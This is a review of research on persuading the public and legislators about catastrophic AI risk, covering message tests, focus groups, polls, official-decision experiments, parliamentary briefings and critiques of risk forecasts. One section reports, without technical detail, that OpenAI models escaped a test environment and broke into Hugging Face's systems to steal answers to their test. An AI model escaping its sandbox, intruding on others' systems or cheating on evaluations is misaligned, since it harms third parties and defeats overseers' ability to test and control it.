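In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations, asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages about AI. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The messages were similar in length but used different tactics, such as warning of a danger, appealing to a consensus or telling a story. In one mental-health message, the speaker said AI was "a good therapist" until it made them doubt what was real.

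In each of 15 questions, people saw four random messages and picked the most and least compelling. The aim was to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. A message scored well if people often picked it as the most compelling and rarely as the least.

Jobs scored highest overall, and the three messages about children did consistently well. Existential risk scored lowest. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

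This method can only rank messages against each other. Even if all 18 had made people more willing to sign a petition, one theme would still have come last. The study had no control group that read nothing, and it didn't check whether anyone signed anything. Each theme's score is also an average of only three messages, so one message can change it a lot. Without the therapist message, the mental-health theme would have scored about zero instead of well below zero. Different messages about existential risk might likewise have scored higher.

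The researchers' own focus groups also cast doubt on the top result, because a message can be compelling without prompting anyone to write to a senator. Participants cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely connected the threat to their own work with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

Weapons of mass destruction scored higher than existential risk, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. An AI-designed pandemic could kill a tenth of humanity, which would meet LEAP's definition of a catastrophe, so an advocate can talk about catastrophe without using existential risk, the least popular theme. A later poll suggests a similar preference. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their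 own.

Trippenbach and colleagues have an interest in the result. They believe AI could cause human extinction, and they want campaigners to build public pressure through worries about jobs and children. They hope this pressure will lead to laws on safety testing and independent audits, which would also help prevent a catastrophe. Their paper argues at length for this strategy before presenting the test. But they concede that such a campaign could stall at shallow measures, such as parental controls for chatbots, which would do nothing to stop a pandemic.

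### A break-in at Hugging Face

The 1983 television film *The Day After* influenced public opinion even though its subject, nuclear war, is existential and might seem abstract, like AI catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues think it worked because viewers had grown up with pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. There had been no comparable disaster involving AI.

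According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, several OpenAI models escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to their test.

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, covers two rounds of focus groups on messages about AI, held in late July and in August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message.

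The July script cited the worries of three heads of AI companies, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, as a reason for people to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For August, Engagious replaced this argument with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants hadn't heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that participants, who had dismissed catastrophe as conjecture in July, now found it plausible.

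In the July round, participants supported six proposed safeguards whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men feared that China wouldn't restrain itself if the United States did, although most of them supported a binding international agreement.

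There was no control group, and Engagious doesn't give the number of participants or their dial scores. The August script also differed from the July one in other ways. It called AI "dehumanizing" instead of claiming that it makes people dumber, and it acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Either change could have made the rest of the script more believable, so the break-in may not fully explain the better response.

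Polls support some of these findings better than others. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which makes those leaders poor messengers. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. That fits the July result, since warnings from company heads were common in those years. It fits the August result less well, because the break-in was public by then and conservatives were no more worried. Perhaps most of them, like the people in the focus groups, hadn't heard about it.

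The finding about safeguards has the strongest support. In the Quinnipiac survey, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. So at least 13% of Americans wanted the standards without having that concern, nearly half of the 27% who weren't concerned or gave no opinion. Advocates of a safety-testing law may therefore not need to persuade people that a catastrophe is likely.

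Unlike a framing device, a real incident also gives people new evidence. People who hear about the Hugging Face incident learn that AI systems can escape a test and attack another company, so they can reasonably worry more. But the models were cheating on a test and killed nobody, and Engagious didn't measure whether participants raised their estimates of the probability of catastrophe far too much.

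### Do warnings distract from present harms?

Critics often argue that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people. They preregistered the experiments by publishing their hypotheses and methods in advance.

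The experiments ran between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants were assigned to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the three sets would differ in content more than in tone.

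Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These effects are modest, but the groups were large and the result held up when the researchers repeated the test. On a ten-point scale, the effect was 0.31 points and wasn't statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

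For the capability question, respondents rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the harm. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone but almost certainly won't might therefore give a high rating. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

There was no consistent sign that reading about existential risk distracted people from AI's immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

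Respondents also rated the impact of catastrophic and immediate harms about equally. This is discouraging for advocates who argue from expected deaths, because that argument matters only to people who think a catastrophe would be vastly worse than, say, biased hiring. The scale may partly explain the result, since people who give misinformation an 8 out of 10 have little room to rate extinction much higher.

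The experiments measured what individuals thought just after reading a few headlines. A government might still spend less on preventing bias because ministers are focused on the risk of extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and concludes that the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open questions.

### Longer warnings

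Longer texts can also change some opinions. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 people were given a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about AI's dangers. One excerpt suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, readers were more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The study was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI.

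The result for society is more reliable. Readers answered the same question before and after reading the packet, and their answers were about 147,000 times more probable if the packet changed opinions than if it had no effect. For safety testing, the researchers asked different questions before and after, always in the same order, so the change in questions could have caused some of the drop.

Another 718 people read neutral articles that either did or didn't describe AI in human terms. The wording made little or no difference to their opinions. Hou and colleagues suggest that a text's content matters more than its style. If the same is true of probabilities, framings that only restate a number may achieve less than advocates hope. But the researchers changed descriptions of AI, not numbers, and restating a number did affect judgments in the study of psychiatric patients.

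The source of a warning may also matter. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such risks, tested each of seven news articles and videos on 50 Americans. Before and after seeing an item, people named three possible causes of human extinction and estimated the probability of extinction. An Economist item raised awareness of AI as a possible cause in 52% of people, against about 30% for two Fox News items. More than 80% of the people who saw the Economist item had some trust in the outlet, compared with 55% to 62% for Fox, so the Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade better.

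That is plausible, but the items also differed in content, and 52% and 30% of 50 people are only 26 and 15. Two of the articles carried the trusted name of Time, but one, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called for AI development to be shut down, raised the average estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 percentage points, and the other raised it by about 4. The study also had no control group, and people who have just read an article about AI are likely to mention AI when asked about extinction.

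*Effective AI Outreach* provides even weaker evidence. It describes a pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risks, and 79% said afterwards that their concern had increased. Asking people whether a message has moved them is a poor substitute for measuring their opinions before and after, because it invites them to say yes.

### An evening at Harvard

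The largest reported estimates come from a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the audience's median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from about 50% before the event to about 70% after it. This change makes the event look more persuasive than it was, because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median could only jump from one range to another. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people whose before and after answers the researchers could match, 29 chose a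 higher range after the event, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

The people who knew least about the subject were the most likely to change their estimates. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to show that experts resist such arguments, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reported a similar result. AI experts who read articles about AI safety became only slightly more concerned, and the change was too small to rule out chance.

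About 180 people chose to spend an evening on a book with that title, and half of them aren't in the matched results. Respondents answered the same questions twice within a little over an hour, with a persuasive talk by Soares in between, and may have felt some pressure to move towards his view even though the survey was anonymous. Soares also co-wrote the study.

The wording of the question matters too, because people had to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", which makes their answers conditional forecasts. AI Impacts had asked AI researchers almost the same question in 2023 without that assumption, and the researchers' median answer was 5%. The assumption probably accounts for some of the gap between 5% and 50%, but the audiences were too different to tell how much. Researchers could measure its effect by giving both versions of the question to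 similar people.

### The same risk in different words

Polls since the warnings of September 2026 suggest widespread worry, but the amount depends on the question. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports a lower figure than Quinnipiac, which found 73% concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Quinnipiac's result doesn't show how likely people think a catastrophe is, because someone who puts the chance at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both be concerned.

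Far fewer people name AI unprompted. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports on surveys that asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. The share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. The Observatory thinks faster AI progress and a summer of incidents with "rogue" AI explain the latest rise. It also warns that the method is rough and that some of the 300 participants plainly didn't take the questions seriously.

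Pollsters have repeatedly tested a comparison of AI with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called for making the prevention of extinction by AI a global priority alongside such dangers. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of the public agreed and 26% disagreed. The most common objection among those who disagreed, raised by 36% of them, was that other priorities were more important, and many named climate change. Comparing AI with other dangers seems to have led some people to rank them.

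Agreement with the same sentence has varied widely elsewhere. Kestin and Soares cite surveys in which 70% of American voters agreed in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, while 93% of their own audience agreed before the talk began. None of these surveys also tested a version that left out pandemics and nuclear war, so they can't show whether the comparison helped.

The largest effect of wording comes from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023. Members of the public gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 when asked for a percentage. A follow-up survey asked for a "1-in-X" chance and gave examples, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The median fell to 1 in 15 million. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) points out that the two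 medians differ by a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, the median in the follow-up was 1 in 30 million.

The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so either change could explain the result. The participants also came up with their own estimates, whereas an official who hears LEAP's 5% has a number to start from. Still, the result should worry advocates who plan to put AI on a list of familiar risks. They expect people to notice that 5% is 15,000 times the chance of being killed by lightning. But people who doubt the 5% may use the same list to place extinction near the bottom, close to death by lightning.

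## What persuades lawmakers and officials?

Messages meant to persuade lawmakers often don't reach them. In the summer of 2020, a research team sent five emails about pandemic science to roughly 3,000 American state legislators who worked on health and family issues. According to COMPASS's *Which state policymakers are reading your science communication emails, really?*, 46% of the legislators opened none of them. However well an email expresses a 5% risk, nearly half of the lawmakers who receive it may never open it.

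### Emails to 7,300 legislators

In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, who direct an AI governance lab at Purdue University, tested which messages about AI would interest legislators. With a non-partisan think tank, they sent all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators one of six emails, chosen at random. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial-recognition error, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others gave expert information with a fact sheet. Some focused on AI's economic and geopolitical effects, and others on its social and ethical ones. A control email gave only basic background on the think tank and a link to its website.

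The emails invited legislators to a webinar that December. Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting who clicked on the story or fact sheet, registered for the webinar or attended it. Stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the control email, and expert information did just as well. The 30% is a relative increase, so if 10 in 100 legislators had responded to the control email, 13 would have responded to a story. Economic and ethical messages did equally well, regardless of the legislator's party.

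This is mildly encouraging for people who write scenarios such as *AI 2027*, because many experts assume that lawmakers mainly need technical information about AI. But Williams's arrest really happened, whereas a scenario about the future is conjecture. The control email also said very little about AI, so part of the 30% may be due only to legislators having something to read. And the experiment measured interest rather than opinion, so a legislator could attend the webinar and come away less worried.

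The effect may also have shrunk since 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released. Legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws were significantly more likely to engage, which suggests that novelty helped.

Telling someone else's story can also backfire. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes trials of emails about substance use. Lawmakers opened and answered the email less often when the sender told another person's story, perhaps because it seemed inauthentic. Nobody can tell a first-hand story about surviving an AI catastrophe, so the nearest substitute is probably an account from someone like Jacob Coxon, who can explain from experience why he left the industry.

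Zelizer's *Limits of Lobbying* provides the best evidence on whether the messenger matters, because it measures legislators' public positions instead of their clicks. In four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, the lobbyists' policy expertise had no detectable effect on those positions. The same information did have an effect when a legislative staffer provided it. A campaign group with a fair presentation of LEAP's forecasts might therefore achieve more by giving it to a legislature's own researchers than directly to members.

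### A hundred times the benefit for five times the money

An official who does read a proposal should be willing to pay more for it if it does more good. *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Toma and Bell, 2022) tested how much more officials would pay. The 191 participants worked in 22 US federal agencies, and their most common pay grade was one below the top of the standard scale.

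Each official read descriptions of six invented programmes, such as one that cared for people with Alzheimer's disease, and chose the highest cost at which each would be worth funding. The options ran from less than $1,000 to $1 billion. Toma and Bell randomly varied how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it achieved its final goal or only a step towards it.

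If officials valued programmes in proportion to their effects, they would pay 100 times as much for 100 times the effect. They actually paid about 4.6 times as much. Their valuations followed the rule

value ∝ impact<sup>0.33</sup>,

where an exponent of 1 would mean exact proportion. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact* describes this as a 33% higher valuation for double the impact, but the exponent implies about 26%.

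Officials responded even less to the number of people reached, with an exponent of 0.24. This matters when presenting risks as expected deaths. LEAP's threshold for a catastrophe is about 800 times the MIT survey's threshold of one million deaths. If officials judged deaths as they judged beneficiaries, they would pay only five times as much to prevent the larger disaster. This extension is speculative because the officials were judging social programmes, not disasters, but it fits the psychic numbing that Slovic found in the public.

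The experiment also included something close to a small probability. Some programmes achieved only a first step, such as getting people to click on an advertisement for a community group, and officials read what share of those people would go on to join. If the share was 1 in 100, the programme was worth a hundredth as much as one that enrolled the same number directly. At the sensitivity Toma and Bell measured, officials would have valued it about a third as much. They would therefore have given the small chance too much weight rather than rounding it down to zero. However, the 1 in 100 was a rate among many people, and officials may treat the chance of a single catastrophe differently.

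To test whether officials simply like launching programmes, whatever their size, Toma and Bell tried two aids that added no information about a programme's effects. One showed two versions of the same programme side by side, and the other was a calculator that converted the total cost into a yearly cost per person helped. The exponent rose from 0.33 to 0.59 with the side-by-side display and to 0.53 with the calculator, so officials would pay roughly 15 and 12 times as much, respectively, for 100 times the effect. Because the aids changed officials' answers without changing the facts, the original answers can't have reflected only what officials wanted.

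A sample of 500 members of the public started with a lower exponent, 0.21, and improved by a similar amount. Using both aids together roughly doubled the gain.

Of the methods covered here, the calculator comes closest to testing how officials respond to expected deaths. An official may not know whether Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package of measures against catastrophe is good value. Dividing the cost by the 181,500 American lives it would save on average gives $2.2 million per life, which the official can compare with the $11.8 million at which the Department of Transportation values a life. The side-by-side method would present a law that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points next to one that cuts it by 0.5.

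These aids also have an advantage over a frightening analogy because they make officials respond more to the size of an effect. They would make a weak AI law look worse and a strong one look better.

But the officials in the experiment could assume the figures were correct, and no one can state the effect of an AI law with similar confidence. The officials were also unusually suited to the task, since Toma and Bell looked for people whose jobs involved using evidence, and only 13% of the 1,469 they invited took part. Politicians with less interest in statistics might gain less from a calculator, or perhaps more, because they would have more room to improve.

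### Words, numbers and a hostage rescue

Intelligence agencies often express probabilities in words rather than numbers, partly because they fear that a number will seem more scientific than the judgment behind it. In 2015, the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express probabilities. If the agencies are right, a minister who hears "5%" may trust the forecast too much.

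*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this fear on 407 national security officials, most of them US military officers around the rank of colonel. The officials considered fictional decisions, such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected site, and others read that the chance was 65%.

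Among 199 officials who considered only this rescue mission, those who read numbers were less willing to support it than those who read words. Average support on a seven-point scale was 4.52 with numbers and 5.33 with words. Support for waiting for more information was higher with numbers, at 4.11 compared with 3.14. If the numbers had created false confidence, they should have made officials readier to attack.

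The overall evidence is weaker than that comparison suggests. The other 208 officials considered three kinds of decision, and numbers lowered their support by an average of only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. Among 1,458 members of the public, the drop was a clearer 0.45 points. The study gives less reason to believe that numbers reliably make officials careful, though numbers didn't make them reckless.

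More caution wouldn't necessarily help advocates of AI policy. A cautious minister might stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, but might also refuse to pass an expensive law until the evidence improves. Waiting in the hostage scenario keeps the helicopters on the ground, while waiting to pass an AI law lets companies continue their work. The probabilities in that scenario also ranged from 50% to 80%, so the results can't show whether an official would ignore a 1% risk.

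In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked people to estimate probabilities themselves. Most of the 35 questions had factual answers, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. A few were forecasts, such as whether Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would be dead or out of the country within six months. People who answered in percentages were more overconfident than those who chose from seven fixed phrases, and the difference was greatest among those who were worst at the task.

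To use a conditional forecast such as LEAP's 10%, officials have to supply their own probability of rapid progress, and they may be too certain of it. A little training may help, and it could be short enough to include in a briefing. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

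### 140 briefings

None of these experiments presented the risk of an AI catastrophe to lawmakers. Campaigners have done so many times, and ControlAI, a group that wants to prohibit superintelligence, has published an unusually detailed account. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) covers 140 introductory briefings in the United Kingdom between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126 of them, and only staff attended the other 14. In the sample, 42% were MPs, 35% were members of the House of Lords, and the rest were from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

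ControlAI asked the lawmakers to support a short public statement that contains no probability. It begins by saying that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority to reduce. It then warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and calls on the government to deliver the binding regulation it has promised for the most powerful AI.

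García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, found that one in three of the lawmakers she had met by mid-May 2025 supported this statement. By February 2026 it had more than 100 supporters, although the staffers and MPs who first saw it had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

In her earlier account of the pitch, she says she avoids opening with "AI poses an extinction risk" because a lawmaker will reply "How so?" and she lacks the standing to answer convincingly. Instead, she quotes the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and hands over the list of signatories. Lawmakers scan the names and sometimes remark that even Bill Gates is there. If they suspect company executives of exaggerating to attract investors, she points to Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks, and to employees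 who were willing to give up shares worth millions.

American conservatives in the Engagious focus groups found the worries of company heads unconvincing. British lawmakers seem to have been more receptive, possibly because the list they saw included independent scientists as well as company heads.

García Martínez also uses an argument about safety standards, which has two premises:

1. AI is comparable to other high-risk sectors.
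2. High-risk sectors have to meet strict safety standards.

It follows that AI should have to meet strict standards too. Her examples are bridges, medicines and aircraft. Unlike Stuart Russell's comparison, which expresses AI risk as a multiple of a nuclear limit, her argument doesn't need an estimate of the risk, and a lawmaker who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Opponents will probably attack the first premise, because engineers can calculate the strength of a bridge but not the safety of an AI model.

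She warns that the conversation can drift into an example's field. A lawmaker who knows about bridges may want to talk about bridges, and ControlAI's meetings last about 45 minutes. Survey experiments don't measure this risk because their participants can't change the subject.

The pitch also needs a concrete request. One parliamentarian stopped García Martínez halfway through and said, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez has since brought up possible next steps earlier in her meetings. Her experience fits the finding that frightening messages work better when people also hear about something effective they can do.

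One staffer objected that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones", she was told. A parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop any project that posed an unacceptable risk. Others thought that a country that couldn't remove videos of suicides from the internet had no hope of managing something as powerful as AI.

The people on this list doubted that AI was powerful, trusted companies to control it, or had lost hope that governments could. None of them accepted that there was a small risk and then dismissed it for being small. Thresholding may therefore be a smaller obstacle in Parliament than advocates assume. However, the pitch made little use of percentages, so lawmakers had few to round down.

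### What the signatures can show

In an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza (2026) and a co-author call ControlAI's campaign one of the fastest and most resource-efficient in recent British political history. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped found, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They disclose this conflict of interest.

They report that 125 parliamentarians had signed by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Of the politicians who didn't already support the cause before their meeting, 48.5% went on to sign. At that rate, 160 meetings with one politician each would produce about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so would have come from people who signed without a meeting or before it started, so the briefing can't have persuaded them.

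Factors besides the pitch clearly helped. García Martínez says that recruitment became easier after the first 40 to 50 supporters, who introduced their colleagues and made signing seem less risky. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes research that makes this plausible. When legislators joined a new committee mid-term, their usual allies began to vote with them more often on that committee's subject. García Martínez also credits the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. Both could have raised the success rate from one in three to nearly one in two even if the argument had not improved.

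Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of the same lawmakers would have signed after a briefing that used LEAP's percentages, or one that never mentioned extinction. Such a comparison is possible, since Zelizer has run experiments that randomly provided state legislators with information about bills. The people who agreed to meet ControlAI, often after repeated emails, were also probably more curious about AI than those who never replied. The 125 supporters are about 9% of all UK parliamentarians.

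How much a signature means is debatable. lgonza considers the statement a demanding request, and the first supporters took some risk by backing an unfamiliar cause. But signing it doesn't commit anyone to a vote. Its sentence about extinction only reports what other people have said, so a lawmaker who puts the risk at 0.1% could honestly sign it.

Fewer people supported a more demanding request. In March 2026, MPs proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, compared with around 46 people who had signed the statement by May. The House of Commons had not yet considered the amendment when the assessment appeared.

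The claim about speed depends on whom one counts. ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, against 45 for Zero Hour, a climate campaign that the assessment considers its closest equivalent. But ControlAI's total includes members of the devolved legislatures, and about half of its supporters in Westminster sit in the Lords. Counting only MPs changes the ranking:

| Campaign | MPs recruited | Time taken | MPs per year |
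|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 months | 35 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |

ControlAI had far fewer advantages than the two faster campaigns. About three people did its parliamentary work, and they started with no contacts and a subject that few lawmakers had heard of. By contrast, polls showed 61% support for an EU referendum before the People's Pledge began, and the Big Ask had a coalition of more than 100 organisations and asked MPs only to sign a parliamentary motion. The claim about efficiency is therefore stronger than the one about speed. The assessment also recommends more funding for ControlAI to reduce extinction risk. Supporting that recommendation would also require showing that signatures lead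 to laws and that the laws would work.

ControlAI has mostly briefed backbenchers, who don't run the government. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, the assessment counts at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Some of those meetings were surely routine, but ministers have had many chances to hear the other side. In the asbestos experiment, a rebuttal cancelled the effect of a risk comparison.

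### Offices in Washington

There is less evidence from the United States. According to lgonza, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time ControlAI staff briefed 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months. In Canada, one person met 100 lawmakers in a similar period, and several hearings on superintelligence followed.

García Martínez quotes a post by an advocate, writing as Mass_Driver, that gives a better idea of what such meetings are like. In December 2024, at least five congressional offices, including some on the Judiciary Committee, were very surprised to learn that whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. Two months later, a member of the House of Representatives didn't know that people can't simply read how a large language model reaches its answers. In April 2025, the director of a district office asked for material to help explain what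 a data centre is.

Mass_Driver was arguing that AI safety needs more advocates, so had a reason to choose striking examples. The examples are also dated, since data centres have become a political issue in their own right. But García Martínez found something similar in Britain, where 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians she had met by May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI. MPs typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems.

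An office that doesn't yet know what rapid AI progress would involve will struggle to judge a forecast that depends on it, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2050, however the advocate restates the number. A briefer has to spend much of a 45-minute meeting explaining how AI works and what the law already covers, so any analogy or count of expected deaths has to fit into the remaining time.

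## Do these framings mislead when the probabilities themselves are in dispute?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no forecast of this risk has a solid basis. If they are right, a framing device makes matters worse, because it makes a figure such as 5% more persuasive when it should carry no weight.

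### No data, no theory and no track record

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can persuade a sceptic by counting similar events in the past, by deducing the risk from a theory, or by pointing to a record of good forecasts. They argue none of these works for extinction by AI.

Counting requires a reference class, the set of past events from which a forecaster estimates the chance of a new one. A car insurer can use accidents among drivers in the same city. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these helps much in estimating whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the difference between car insurance and AI is one of degree. A Greek exit from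 the euro looked unique in 2015, but forecasters could still compare it with other failed negotiations.

Even plentiful data can be useless for estimating the risk of extinction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous writer titotal extrapolates from a regular pattern in the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Extending the pattern to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will wipe out humanity in the next 50 years. But the recorded death tolls span three orders of magnitude, and the estimate assumes that the pattern holds for another seven. If the trend curved down very slightly, the answer could be 1,000 times lower.

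A good theory can make up for missing data. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer large ones are. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin the world's harvests. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and government, which nobody can model in this way. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people would lose control of it.

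As a partial remedy, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) suggests tracing the ways a hazard could lead to harm and estimating how likely each one is. Joseph Carlsmith's six-step argument did something similar. His argument gives officials reasons to examine, but the probability at each step is still a judgment, which is why his reviewers could disagree so widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that takes AI dangers seriously, also acknowledges that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom).

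That leaves judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the best exercise of its kind. Participants spent months on it and could earn money by persuading one another. Their forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 still differed enormously:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
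| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Half the AI experts gave estimates outside the range from 0.25% to 12%, a quarter below it and a quarter above it. The organisers reported that few people changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found no quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster, only the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

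### A hundred million forecasts

Officials can't rely on a forecaster's past accuracy in place of reasons when the event is rare. To show why, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they are asked about. F always reports it. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance.

F is plainly better, but it would take a very long time to prove it. Suppose a judge uses the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the calculation is roughly this:

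1. Call G's minimum *ε*, here 0.01. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below *ε*, which is one event in 100.
2. On those events, F's expected lead is also roughly proportional to *ε*, so over all events it is about *ε*<sup>2</sup>, or 0.0001.
3. Luck moves each score by far more than that. Its effect on the average of *N* scores shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*.
4. F's lead therefore shows through only when 1/√*N* is about as small as *ε*<sup>2</sup>, which makes *N* about 1/*ε*<sup>4</sup>, or 100 million.

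With the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, the answer is about a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a habit of overestimating rare events is "simply empirically undetectable".

That is too strong. Their calculation assumes that F and G answer different questions, so luck affects each one's score separately. On that assumption, 100 million is too low, and a fuller calculation gives about two billion. If F and G answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and about 110,000 questions would be enough. If an organiser picked only events with a true chance below 1%, about 1,100 would be enough. Nobody knows the true chances in advance, but an organiser could run a large tournament on events that look rare, such as a particular government falling in a particular week.

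A forecaster who passed this test would have shown skill at predicting coups and resignations, but that skill may not carry over to AI, which lacks a reference class. Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's case therefore depends on the missing reference class, and the arithmetic adds less than it seems to.

They also suspect that the errors tend to be overestimates, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They deliberately leave out reasons why the forecasts might be too low, because they think the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict other people's freedom.

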